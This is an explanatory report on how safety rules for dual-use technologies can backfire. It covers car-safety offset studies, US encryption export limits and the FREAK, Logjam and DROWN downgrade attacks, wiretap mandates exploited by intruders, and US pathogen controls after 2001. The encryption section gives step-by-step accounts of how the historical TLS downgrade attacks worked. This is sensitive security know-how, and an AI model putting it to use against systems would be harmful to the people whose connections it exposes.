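# Documented cases where safety rules for dual-use technology increased risk

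## How a safety rule can increase risk, and what counts as proof

In the 1990s, United States export rules required software makers to weaken the encryption in products they sold abroad. In 2015, years after the government had relaxed the rules, researchers showed that an attacker could still force many browsers and websites, including American ones, to use that weak encryption.

A dual-use technology is a technology, material or body of knowledge that has legitimate uses and can also cause serious harm. Examples include encryption, research on dangerous viruses and opioid painkillers. Finance is analogous, since an economy needs bank lending but reckless lending can wreck it. Governments write rules for all of these to make people safer, and people and firms respond to the rules. An offset is a response that cancels part of a rule's safety benefit. A reversal is an outcome in which total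 expected harm is higher with the rule than without it. In loose arguments about regulation, people often treat evidence of an offset as evidence of a reversal, even though a rule that loses half its benefit still reduces harm.

Four mechanisms explain most of the increases in risk. Risk compensation means that people take more risk because they are, or feel, better protected. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) gives the example of consumers who leave the childproof cap off the medicine bottle. Displacement means that restricted activity moves to another place, product, supplier or legal form, as when a patient whose prescription has run out buys pills from a dealer. A perverse compliance incentive exists when the harmful way of obeying a rule is less burdensome than the safe way. For example, a bank that faces fines for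 missing a suspicious payment, but none for reporting innocent ones, has reason to report nearly everything and overwhelm the police with reports. Security theater means measures that look protective and take money or effort but hardly reduce the risk. A laboratory can count its vials of a bacterium every week, but a thief can take an invisible trace and grow it elsewhere without changing the count. Security theater does little damage by itself, but it raises risk when it uses up money or attention that real protection needed, or when people trust it and become less careful.

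### The accounting

Suppose a rule stops N units of some activity, each with an expected harm of h (the chance of an accident times its severity, say). A share d of the activity reappears elsewhere; this is the displaced share. Each displaced unit is k times as dangerous as an original one, and k is the hazard ratio. The rule may also drive out protective work, such as safety studies that a laboratory abandons, and L is the harm that this work would have prevented. The change in total harm is then

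ΔH = N·h·(d·k − 1) + L

A negative result means that the rule made people safer. If a rule stops 1,000 units of activity that each cause one unit of harm, 40 percent of the activity is displaced, and no protective work is lost, the rule removes 1,000 units of harm and the displaced activity adds back 400·k. If the displaced activity is twice as dangerous, it adds back 800 units and the rule still prevents 200. If it is three times as dangerous, it adds back 1,200 and the rule increases harm. The break-even point is k = 1/0.4 = 2.5. If the rule also stops protective work that would have prevented 100 units of harm, the break-even point drops to 2.25, because d·k now has to exceed only 1 − L/(N·h) = 0.9 for the rule to increase harm.

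People who argue that a rule backfired usually have evidence about how much of the activity moved elsewhere instead of stopping, but that is rarely enough to prove it. If 80 percent of the activity moves and the rest stops, the rule still reduces harm when the new version is only slightly more dangerous. A rule that moves only 10 percent can backfire if the new version is more than ten times as dangerous.

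Risk compensation needs a small adjustment, because the whole activity continues under new conditions instead of moving elsewhere. So d is 1, or more than 1 if the added safety attracts more use, and k is the new hazard per unit divided by the old. Engineers at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, estimated around 1980 that the first airbags would cut the probability of injury by 20 percent, according to Winston and colleagues. If drivers don't change how they drive, k is 0.8. If they drive in a way that raises their risk by 25 percent, they cancel the gain, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

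### What happened with cars

Economists have tested risk compensation in cars for half a century, though few people would class the family car as dual-use. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made carmakers fit safety devices including seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20 percent higher without these devices.

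The economist Sam Peltzman checked that figure against the record in a 1975 article, *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*. His theory was that drivers trade safety against "driving intensity", which includes speed and tailgating, so they drive more intensely when a device makes crashes less harmful. Peltzman and Strong recount in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that a research assistant estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules, compared it with the actual rate, and found no visible benefit. The data suggested that the rules had saved some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents. Peltzman concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate", a line that the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) reprints. He was claiming that riskier driving had cancelled out the rules' benefit, not that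 the rules had raised the death rate. A companion study, Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, was more cautious about the mechanism and found the evidence "broadly consistent" with some increase in risk-taking.

The result did not hold up well. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that the model combined different kinds of death, including motorcyclists', and found after correcting for this that regulation had reduced deaths. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model with richer data and found little or no offset. Other studies reached intermediate results. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset, but it appeared much smaller than the engineering benefit. Chirinko and Harper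 (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, found an offset large enough to leave only a modest net benefit, though their estimate was imprecise. Peltzman now calls the 1975 article "a primitive piece of work" but defends the idea of an offsetting response. As Peltzman and Strong present it, the critics dispute the size of that response.

In all of these studies, comparing deaths before and after a rule would reveal little about the rule's effect. Maheshri and Winston (2026) note in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that the US road death rate fell by about 3 percent a year on average from 1920 to 2010. At that pace, the rate would fall 14 percent in the five years after a rule that had no effect. A rule can also wrongly look harmful, because legislators often act when harm is already rising, and the harm may keep rising afterward. Some harm also moves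 to a category that people aren't tracking, for example from drivers to pedestrians or from prescription pills to heroin.

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, avoided much of this problem. American states adopted seat belt laws at different times, beginning with New York in December 1984. This created a natural experiment, in which researchers can estimate the effect of a real event because it affects some groups and not others. Cohen and Einav used data from all the states for 1983 to 1997 and separated deaths inside cars from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A driver's seat belt cannot protect a pedestrian, so if belts make drivers careless, deaths outside cars should rise with belt use.

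Cohen and Einav's simplest regression gave the absurd result that wearing seat belts increases deaths among car occupants. The likely reason is that people buckle up where the roads are dangerous. When they compared each state with itself over time, higher belt use was associated with fewer occupant deaths. The protective effect roughly doubled when they used only the changes in belt use caused by the laws. The simplest regression also linked belt use to more deaths outside cars, but that pattern disappeared in the more careful analysis.

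The study found no statistically significant compensation, but that does not rule out a real effect. At the top of the estimate's 95 percent interval, a 1 percent rise in belt use would add about 10 deaths to the roughly 5,000 a year outside cars. The same rise would prevent about 47 of the roughly 35,000 deaths inside them, so even on this pessimistic reading, belts would prevent far more deaths than they caused.

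One of Cohen and Einav's results points the other way. When they analyzed the laws themselves instead of belt use, and used the logarithm of the death rate, laws that let police stop a driver merely for being unbelted were associated with 8 or 9 percent more deaths outside cars. The effect disappeared in the linear version, and they did not explain it. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2019. The stricter laws cut deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 percent, and the main estimates again showed no rise in deaths outside cars. The logarithmic result faded in the longer data, but most versions that weighted states by population did show a rise where states had tightened an existing law, so a small offset remains possible.

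The best evidence for a large offset on ordinary roads comes from Winston and colleagues, who followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. About 270 of them switched to a car with an airbag, and about as many to one with antilock brakes. Neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and Winston and colleagues infer that drivers traded the added safety for faster trips. But the sample contained only 16 accidents with evident injury or worse, too few to reliably distinguish a complete offset from a 20 percent benefit.

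Maheshri and Winston point out that crash tests and studies of police reports estimate that seat belts cut deaths by 40 to 60 percent, while studies of whole states find a cut of about 10 percent. They attribute the gap to the first group of studies, which look only at crashes and so cannot detect a change in how often people crash. That criticism is fair, but the two figures also measure different things. If half of all occupants already wear belts, and a belt halves the wearer's risk of dying, a 1 percent rise in belt use should cut deaths inside cars by about a third of 1 percent. Cohen and Einav found 0.13 percent. The difference in what is measured therefore explains only part of the gap. The rest could include extra risks that drivers take that endanger themselves, which a count of pedestrian deaths would miss. Riskier driving may offset part of the benefit of seat belts, but it is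 very unlikely to outweigh it.

### When compensation can exceed the benefit

By contrast, *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 had no average effect on the number of driver casualties because changes in driver behavior fully offset them. In *Notes on risk compensation*, Philip Trammell offers a reason why the offset should be much larger in some activities than in others, and shows that it can exceed 100 percent even when everyone is rational.

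Trammell's running example is an AI developer, but the model fits anyone who uses something risky. Other people supply an amount of safety effort, S. The user then picks a level of use, C, counted in units of benefit to the user. The probability of avoiding disaster is e^(−C/S), so heavier use lowers it and safety effort raises it. A disaster leaves the user with nothing. Otherwise the user gets C + b, where b is the value of doing without the technology altogether. The user therefore maximizes

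e^(−C/S) · (C + b)

and the best choice is C = S − b, or no use at all if S is below b. Beyond that point, every extra unit of safety effort brings an extra unit of use.

The probability of avoiding disaster is then e^(−(1 − b/S)). If b is zero, the probability is about 37 percent however much safety effort anyone supplies, which is a full offset. If b is 1, each increase in S benefits the user but makes disaster more likely. At S = 1 the user abstains and disaster is impossible. The probability of avoiding disaster falls to 61 percent at S = 2 and 47 percent at S = 4.

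A safety improvement increases risk when two conditions hold. Life without the technology must be better than the disaster, and present use must be far below the level that people would choose if safety were no concern. The first is usually true, so the second usually decides whether risk rises. Suppose that use beyond C = 3 brings no further benefit. Compensation then stops once S reaches 4, and by S = 8 the probability of avoiding disaster has recovered to 69 percent. Trammell sees this pattern in aviation. Hardly anyone would fly if aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so the first safety improvements led to more crashes in total. Once flying was common, reckless flying offered passengers almost nothing, and further improvements made each flight safer. In motor racing, by contrast, a little more speed often wins the race, and danger keeps the driver from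 going faster.

Trammell expects compensation to be partial in most cases, because the second condition often fails and users take time to respond. Evaluators may therefore measure a rule's benefit before users have compensated for it. The model contains no data, and its exact results depend on the functions chosen, but it suggests that a rule that both improves safety and caps use is less exposed to compensation than one that only improves safety.

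### Three grades of evidence

"It will backfire" is a common argument against any kind of reform, so a claim that a safety rule increased risk needs more support than a plausible mechanism. Such claims fall into three grades.

The highest level of proof is a measured increase in harm. This requires counting the deaths, infections or losses, including those in places where the activity moved, and comparing the total with a credible estimate of what would have happened without the rule. Laws that take effect at different times in different places, like those Cohen and Einav used, can provide that estimate.

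The next level down is evidence that measures exposure or offset but not harm. Researchers have documented a new weakness, a shift of activity or a loss of protective work, but nobody has shown that total harm went up. In the formula, they have measured d or L but are guessing k. The weak export ciphers belong at this level because researchers could count the vulnerable websites, but no one has counted victims.

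Cases in the lowest grade are plausible but untested. The mechanism makes sense and there may be anecdotes, but no one has measured the response to the rule or the harm.

The grade applies to a claim rather than to a rule, since a rule's displacement effects can be well measured while its effects on deaths are untested. Claims about rare catastrophes, such as a pandemic that starts in a laboratory, may never earn the highest grade because there are too few events to compare. A low grade in those cases means that nobody knows whether the rule increased or reduced risk.

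## Encryption weakened by law: export limits and wiretap access

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a number, and its length in bits determines how many keys an attacker might have to try. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, and each extra bit doubles the count. In the early 1990s, US law still classed most products that could encrypt messages as munitions, and a company needed the State Department's approval to sell them abroad.

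*Export Controls* (1996), a chapter in the National Research Council's study of US cryptography policy, describes two aims of the export limits. The government wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign communications. It also wanted to use licensing to see what companies were building and to influence it.

In 1992 the government and the software industry agreed that companies could export mass-market software after a single review if it encrypted messages with 40-bit keys. Stronger products needed case-by-case approval, which vendors found slow and unpredictable, although banks and the foreign offices of US firms could usually get it. The National Research Council's committee found no technical basis for the 40-bit figure and concluded that it was probably a political compromise.

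The shortcut also limited public keys, which a browser and a website can use to agree on a message key over a network where others may be listening. Anyone can use a public key to encrypt a message, but only the key's owner can decrypt it. In RSA, a widely used public-key system, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who works out the two primes can decrypt the messages. The export rules capped this product at 512 bits, or about 155 decimal digits.

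The 40-bit limit was too weak even while it was in force. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA recovered a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also recovered one in eight days, using a single $83,000 graphics computer.

Netscape designed SSL, the protocol that first secured web traffic, while these rules applied. American servers had to communicate with browsers with strong encryption at home and with weak encryption abroad. As the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Attack of the week* (2015), SSL's designers therefore had the server and browser negotiate the best encryption method that both supported, and the options included deliberately weak "export" methods. TLS, which replaced SSL and secures most web traffic today, inherited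 these weak methods.

### How a downgrade attack works

A modern browser and a modern website should never choose the export mode, since both support something better. A downgrade attack makes them use it anyway. The attacker has to be in a position to alter the messages that pass between them, for instance by running the Wi-Fi network in a café. In the attack called FREAK, there are seven steps:

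1. The browser sends the website a request for ordinary RSA encryption. The two sides have no shared key yet, so this message travels unencrypted.
2. The attacker changes the request to one for export-grade RSA.
3. The website's server still supports the export mode, so it replies with a 512-bit public key. It signs this weak key with its long-term key, which proves that the weak key really comes from the website.
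4. A correctly written browser would reject a weak key that it had not requested. Because of a programming error, the vulnerable browser accepts it.
5. The attacker factors the 512-bit number into its two primes, which reveals the matching private key.
6. The browser picks a secret from which both sides will compute their message keys, encrypts it with the weak public key and sends it. The attacker decrypts it.
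7. The attacker can now read everything in the session, including passwords, and insert false content.

TLS guards against tampering with the negotiation. At the end of it, each side sends a code computed from all the messages it has sent and received, and a mismatch ends the connection. But the codes depend on the secret the two sides have just agreed on, so an attacker who has already recovered that secret can forge them.

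The fifth step takes hours, longer than any browser will wait. However, creating a new RSA key takes some computation, so by default the popular Apache server software made one export key at startup and reused it until the next restart. An attacker could factor that key once and then break any connection to the site that he could intercept.

### FREAK, Logjam and DROWN

Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *A Messy State of the Union*, found the error behind FREAK by sending TLS programs unexpected sequences of messages and recording which sequences they accepted. Programmers had written correct code for each mode but combined the modes incorrectly, so a browser in ordinary mode would accept a message that belonged to export mode. The error affected Apple's Safari and the OpenSSL library, which Android used.

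When the researchers announced FREAK in March 2015, scans showed that 36.7 percent of the 14 million sites with browser-trusted certificates still supported export-grade RSA. According to Green, most of these appeared to belong to content distribution networks, which deliver web pages for many other sites. Among popular sites, the share was about 12 percent, according to Princeton CITP's *FREAK Attack*. Nadia Heninger, a cryptographer then at the University of Pennsylvania, factored the 512-bit keys on rented cloud computers in about seven and a half hours each, for $104. The team demonstrated the attack on the public website of the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency for which the weak keys had been designed.

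A vulnerable server endangered only people using vulnerable browsers. David Adrian, who helped run the scans, reports in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* that 18 percent of 1.2 million page loads on a test site came from such browsers. The figure is rough because visitors had chosen to visit the site and browser makers were already issuing fixes.

Logjam, made public in May 2015, attacks a different way of agreeing on a key, called Diffie-Hellman, and did not need a browser bug. In Diffie-Hellman, each side picks a private number, combines it with a large prime that both sides know, and sends the result. Both can then compute the same secret, but an eavesdropper would have to solve a hard mathematical problem, the discrete logarithm, to find it. The export version limited the prime to 512 bits. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*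 that the server's signature covered the prime but not the name of the chosen mode. An attacker could therefore request the export mode from the server and pass its signed reply to a browser that had requested ordinary Diffie-Hellman. The browser's only defense was to reject short primes, and the major browsers did not yet do so.

Most of the work of computing a discrete logarithm depends only on the prime, and many websites used the same prime because it was built into many versions of Apache. After a week of calculations for each of the two most common primes, the team could break an individual connection in a median of 70 seconds. Browsers don't normally wait that long, but the researchers could keep a Firefox connection open indefinitely by sending it harmless warning messages. They found that 8.4 percent of the HTTPS sites among the top million, or about 45,000, supported the export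 mode. About 82 percent of these used a single prime, so one week of computing exposed about 37,000 popular sites. In their public summary, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) also report that 14.8 percent of servers using the main protocol for sending mail with encryption were vulnerable.

DROWN, which followed in March 2016, could decrypt connections that had never used a weak mode. It relied on SSLv2, a 1995 version of SSL that many servers still supported, though modern browsers did not. *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) describes an attacker who records about 1,000 modern connections, each containing a secret encrypted with the server's RSA key. The attacker then sends altered copies of these secrets to a server that uses the same RSA key for SSLv2, and requests a 40-bit export option. The server decrypts whatever it receives and encrypts its reply with a key based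 on the result. Only 40 bits of that key are secret, so the attacker can find them by trying every possibility. A valid reply reveals a few bytes of the decrypted message. After about 40,000 such connections, the attacker can reconstruct one of the original secrets.

The attack decrypts roughly one in every 1,000 recorded connections, though one may be enough if it contains a password. The computation took under eight hours and cost $440 on rented machines. The attack worked against 33 percent of HTTPS servers, or 11.5 million. Only 17 percent supported SSLv2 themselves, but many others shared a key with a machine that did, such as a mail server.

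The export rules were only one cause of these attacks. FREAK also required a browser bug, Logjam a badly designed signature, and DROWN an obsolete protocol with other serious flaws. A faster version of DROWN exploited programming errors in OpenSSL to avoid the large computation, and took less than a minute on one processor. But FREAK and Logjam would have been impossible without a 512-bit option to fall back on, and the general form of DROWN was practical because of the 40-bit option. The rules also made the protocols more complicated, which made mistakes more likely.

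### Why the weak mode outlived the rule

According to Heninger's slides, *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*, the Commerce Department took over most encryption licensing in 1996 and loosened the rules for mass-market and open-source software in 2000. The next version of TLS, published in 2006, dropped the export options, but mainstream software still supported them in 2015.

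The first reason was compatibility. Some old programs supported nothing stronger than the export mode, so a site that switched it off would lose the people using them. Adrian notes that the standard advice to server operators was to support every method for this reason. The National Research Council had observed in 1996 that once an organization builds software into its operations, everything it adds later has to work with that software.

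Before 2015, operators also saw no harm from leaving the export mode in place, and many had never chosen it, because it came with the software. Experts knew that export keys were weak, but they thought that modern browsers would never accept them, that almost no servers still offered them, and that factoring a key for every connection was too much trouble. Research in 2015 disproved all three assumptions. Repeal had ended the legal duty to offer weak encryption, but nobody was required to remove the export mode.

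Trusted sites dropped export-grade RSA quickly once there was a reason to. The share supporting it fell from 36.7 percent on March 3, 2015, to 6.5 percent a week later and 1.8 percent after a year. A few content distribution networks probably account for much of the first drop, since each could fix many sites at once. The share of HTTPS servers vulnerable to DROWN fell more slowly, from 33 to 28 percent in the first 25 days, perhaps because an operator had to find every other machine that used the same key.

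### Did the industry move abroad?

American software companies warned that the controls would send foreign customers to foreign suppliers. US chipmakers now make the same argument about export controls on AI chips. The best-known count of foreign encryption products is *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey led by George Washington University. It identified 805 products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 of them used strong algorithms, and the survey rated their average quality as comparable to that of American products.

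Some foreign companies built their business on the American export limits. Baltimore Technologies, based in Britain and Ireland, sold a program that routed traffic from export-grade browsers through its own 128-bit encryption. The German company Brokat offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European market for internet banking software, according to a government advisory committee quoted in the survey. Some American work also moved abroad. Green recounts that RSA Security hired foreign developers to write its encryption libraries because importing strong encryption was easier than exporting it.

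The survey shows that alternatives existed. It counted products rather than sales or users, so it can't show how many customers switched because of the controls. Internet use was growing quickly, so foreign firms would have released more products even without the controls, and the researchers did not update their list of American products for comparison. They also found most of the new entries by searching the web, so part of the increase may reflect better searching. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work.

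The government could make a reasonable case that the export controls worked as intended. The National Research Council's committee concluded in 1996 that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign firms offered ordinary programs with built-in encryption, such as word processors or browsers, which most customers wanted. Many of the foreign products on an earlier list were separate security tools, and the committee found serious weaknesses in several products by reading their brochures and manuals. One British product accepted a one-character password. The committee added that American products were not necessarily better.

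The committee also noted two limits to the government's case. Major powers wrote their own encryption, so export rules could not stop them. And few people used encryption even in the United States, where anyone could buy it, so the controls were probably only part of the reason foreigners did not. The committee recommended relaxing the controls gradually but keeping some.

Displacement of sales to foreign vendors could leave intelligence agencies worse off than free exports would have. An agency that cannot read a German product has lost as much access as one that cannot read an American product, and it also knows less about how the product works, because American exporters had to show their designs to the government. The hazard ratio in the first section's formula is therefore somewhat above 1. Because the ratio is still close to 1, the controls would have damaged intelligence collection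 only if nearly all the restricted sales had moved to strong foreign products, and in 1996 foreign vendors had not filled the gap. Taken alone, the evidence on displacement suggests that it was offsetting more of the controls' benefit by 1999, but not all of it.

The stronger argument against the controls is that they weakened encryption for the people they were meant to protect. American law placed no limit on encryption sold at home, but US technology companies made about half their sales abroad. Supporting two versions of a product was expensive, so many companies shipped the weak one everywhere. Netscape offered a 40-bit browser for download and sold a stronger one in shops, and far more Americans used the download because it was easier to get. Microsoft supplied Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which domestic customers could replace but often would not. The committee concluded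 that the controls had reduced the strength of encryption in many products available to Americans. This reduction is part of L in the formula, the protection lost because of the rule. No one has estimated how much crime or espionage it allowed, and the value of the intelligence the controls preserved is secret, so their net effect remains unknown.

### Exposure without known victims

One objection is that FREAK, Logjam and DROWN were laboratory attacks. There is no well-documented case of criminals using any of them. One reason is that FREAK required a vulnerable browser, a vulnerable server that reused its key, and an attacker positioned between them. Logjam needed enough computing power that it was more likely to be a tool for advanced attackers, as Threatpost reported in 2016. An ordinary thief can send a fake bank email with much less effort.

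Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) accepts that FREAK did not suit common criminals well but argues that it would have been cheap and very useful for a state seeking intelligence. Such an attacker may already control part of a network and has no reason to reveal what it has read. The lack of known victims is therefore weak evidence against spying, though it is fairly good evidence against widespread fraud, which people tend to notice. The published costs come from 2015 and 2016, and factoring a 512-bit number took far more computing in the 1990s, so the danger to ordinary users grew as the rule's original purpose faded. Because no losses are documented, the claim that the export rules increased risk stays in the middle grade of evidence.

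### Wiretap systems in the wrong hands

Intruders have broken into telephone networks. In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires carriers to build their networks so that they can deliver a suspect's calls to legally authorized investigators. Regulators extended it to broadband and many internet phone services in 2005. Supporters wanted the law because digital switching and mobile phones were making court-ordered wiretaps harder to carry out. The risk is that someone without authorization may take control of the interception system. CALEA does not require weak encryption, and a carrier need not decrypt a customer's messages if it doesn't hold the key.

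In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone Greece's network, including those of the prime minister, senior ministers and the mayor of Athens. The computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the operation in *The Athens Affair* (2007). Vodafone's switches, made by Ericsson, contained software for lawful interception, which Ericsson supplied because many countries require it. Vodafone had not bought the companion system that operators use to start and record lawful taps. The intruders planted their own software in the switches, activated the interception functions and sent copies of the calls to prepaid phones. The operation was discovered in early 2005, after an update to the planted software caused text messages to fail. Vodafone then had the software removed, which made the intruders harder to trace.

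The Athens case shows that an interception function can be used against the government whose police it is meant to help. It is weaker evidence about legal mandates, because the function was in Greece as part of a standard product and Vodafone was not using it. The management system was also missing, so there was no normal record of taps that might have revealed the intrusion. A carrier that complied fully with a wiretap law might have been better protected.

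The American case involves systems that the law did require. In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into the networks of several US carriers, including AT&T and Verizon, and might have had access for months to the systems that carriers use to answer court-authorized wiretap requests. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed part of this in a joint statement on November 13, 2024. They said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied certain information subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests.

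The statement did not say that the hackers had entered through the wiretap systems or used them to listen to calls. Intruders with that much control of a network could have taken call records without CALEA. The wiretap systems added information about whom the government was watching, which would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service whose agents might be among the targets. The required systems therefore very likely caused some harm, but its size is secret, and so is much of the benefit from investigations that depend on wiretaps. Athens and Salt Typhoon disprove the assumption that only authorized people will use mandated access, but neither proves that such access does more harm than good overall. In December 2024, CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, in which the company that carries a message cannot read it. Law enforcement agencies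 had warned for years that such encryption would block their investigations.

In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US carriers, ruled that CALEA, the law requiring carriers to provide wiretap access, already obliged them to secure their networks against unlawful access. It also proposed that carriers certify security plans every year. In November 2025, under new leadership, the commission voted two to one to withdraw both the ruling and the proposal. The majority said that the ruling had misread the law and that carriers had agreed to strengthen their defenses voluntarily. The vote removed the broader security duty but left the wiretap requirement in place.

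### The British order to Apple

The British government has tried to get access to stored data that Apple itself cannot read. Apple's Advanced Data Protection is an optional setting that encrypts most of a customer's iCloud data, including backups, with keys that only the customer holds. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the government had secretly ordered Apple to provide a way to access this data, including data belonging to users in other countries. The order was a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which forbids companies to reveal that they have received one. The government argues that terrorists and child abusers store evidence in the cloud, and that investigators would still need a separate warrant to read any person's data.

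Two weeks after the report, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain and said existing users there would eventually have to turn it off. It did not announce a means of access. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, said Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the *Financial Times* reported that the British government had issued a new order in September, this time limited to British users' data. Apple said it still could not offer the feature in Britain.

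Without the setting, Apple holds the keys to most of a customer's backups and can hand over the contents under a valid warrant. British police therefore gained much of the access they wanted to new customers' data, even though Apple had not publicly agreed to build anything. A hacker or dishonest employee who obtained Apple's keys could read the same data. Customers certainly lost protection, but nobody has published how many would have used the setting, whether anyone has stolen data it would have protected, or how many cases the police have solved because of the change.

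## US controls on dangerous pathogens after the 2001 anthrax letters

In the fall of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax, and five died. Congress then tightened control over the microbes and toxins that terrorists might use as weapons. Scientists need the same microbes to develop vaccines, treatments and tests, so rules that slow their work could leave people less protected against an attack or a natural outbreak. The case that these rules backfired therefore depends mostly on L in the first section's formula, the harm that abandoned protective work would have prevented.

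### From transfers to possession

Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, traces the controls to 1995, when an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group bought plague bacteria from a supplier of laboratory cultures. Police recovered the vials unopened. No law prohibited him from having the bacteria, and the man eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Morse worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and co-chaired the committee that drafted the government's response, so he is well informed but not neutral.

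A 1996 law required the government to list the pathogens and toxins that most threatened public health, which became known as select agents. From April 1997, laboratories had to register with the CDC to ship or receive a select agent, but not to keep one they already had. As a result, the CDC's list was probably incomplete when the FBI asked it in 2001 which laboratories held the Ames strain of anthrax, the strain in the letters. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), investigators made their own list from inventories and from the CDC's records of every anthrax transfer since 1997. They identified 16 American laboratories that might have the strain and later confirmed 15.

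Two laws closed the loophole. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 26, 2001, made it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justified, with a penalty of up to 10 years in prison. It also barred "restricted persons" from possessing select agents. Restricted persons include people with serious criminal convictions, users of illegal drugs, and most citizens of countries that the State Department considers sponsors of terrorism. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 required laboratories to register if they possessed or used a select agent, and it extended the list to diseases of animals and crops. Everyone with access must give fingerprints and pass an FBI records check, and government inspectors visit the laboratories. By the end of 2012, the program covered more than 400 facilities and about 13,000 people.

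At first the same security rules applied to every agent on the list, although some were much more dangerous than others. Since 2012 the government has reserved its strictest requirements for a group called Tier 1, which began with 13 agents. *Trimming tiers* (2025) reports that the whole list grew from 46 agents to 79 by 2008, and that the government then cut it to 66. The government has changed Tier 1 only twice, both times to add agents. It has published no criteria for taking an agent off the list, so a laboratory cannot easily argue that the burden on its work is no longer justified.

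### Fewer papers for the money

Dias and colleagues (2010), a team led by Elizabeth Casman at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best measurement of how much the rules harmed research. They counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola virus before and after 2002 and divided the counts by the research funding for each. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not on the list. Morse reports their figures, and the last two columns of the table are calculated from them.

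| Organism | Papers per $1 million, before 2002 | After 2002 | Decline | Decline relative to the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold | none |

The comparison with *Klebsiella* matters because research was becoming more expensive anyway. If anthrax research had become less productive only as fast as *Klebsiella* research, a million dollars would have produced about 11 papers after 2002 instead of 3. For Ebola, it would have produced about 9 instead of 6. News reports usually quoted the larger, uncorrected declines. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, for example, Casman estimates that the cost of research rose about fivefold for anthrax and twofold for Ebola. Graber, in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, says that the *Klebsiella* figures stayed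 the same, which would make the correction unnecessary, but this conflicts with Morse's numbers. The net decline for anthrax is imprecise because it depends on a small rounded number. If the true figure after 2002 was between 2.5 and 3.5 papers, the decline was between about 3.2-fold and 4.4-fold.

Funding rose so much after the attacks that the number of papers published each year increased markedly, and more institutions took part. New scientists entered the field, though many didn't stay. International collaboration fell in anthrax research but not in Ebola research. The measured loss is therefore a shortfall from what the same money could have bought, not a fall in the amount of research.

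Morse argues that the rules may not explain all of the lost efficiency. Dias and colleagues did not consider what kind of research the money paid for. Laboratory animals had become more expensive, and animal studies in high-security laboratories cost a great deal. Universities were also making scientists charge more of their salaries to research grants. The salary change should have affected *Klebsiella* research as well, so the control probably removes most of its effect, but it cannot remove the effects of the other factors. A dollar spent on testing a vaccine in monkeys probably yields fewer papers than a dollar spent on basic biology, and after 2001 the government badly wanted vaccines. Some of the decline may reflect a shift toward work that protects people more directly.

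Anthrax and Ebola laboratories faced the same federal law, so the difference between the two pathogens also suggests that something besides the rules had an effect. One possible explanation is that the new requirements added proportionally less to the cost of Ebola research, which already required the highest level of containment.

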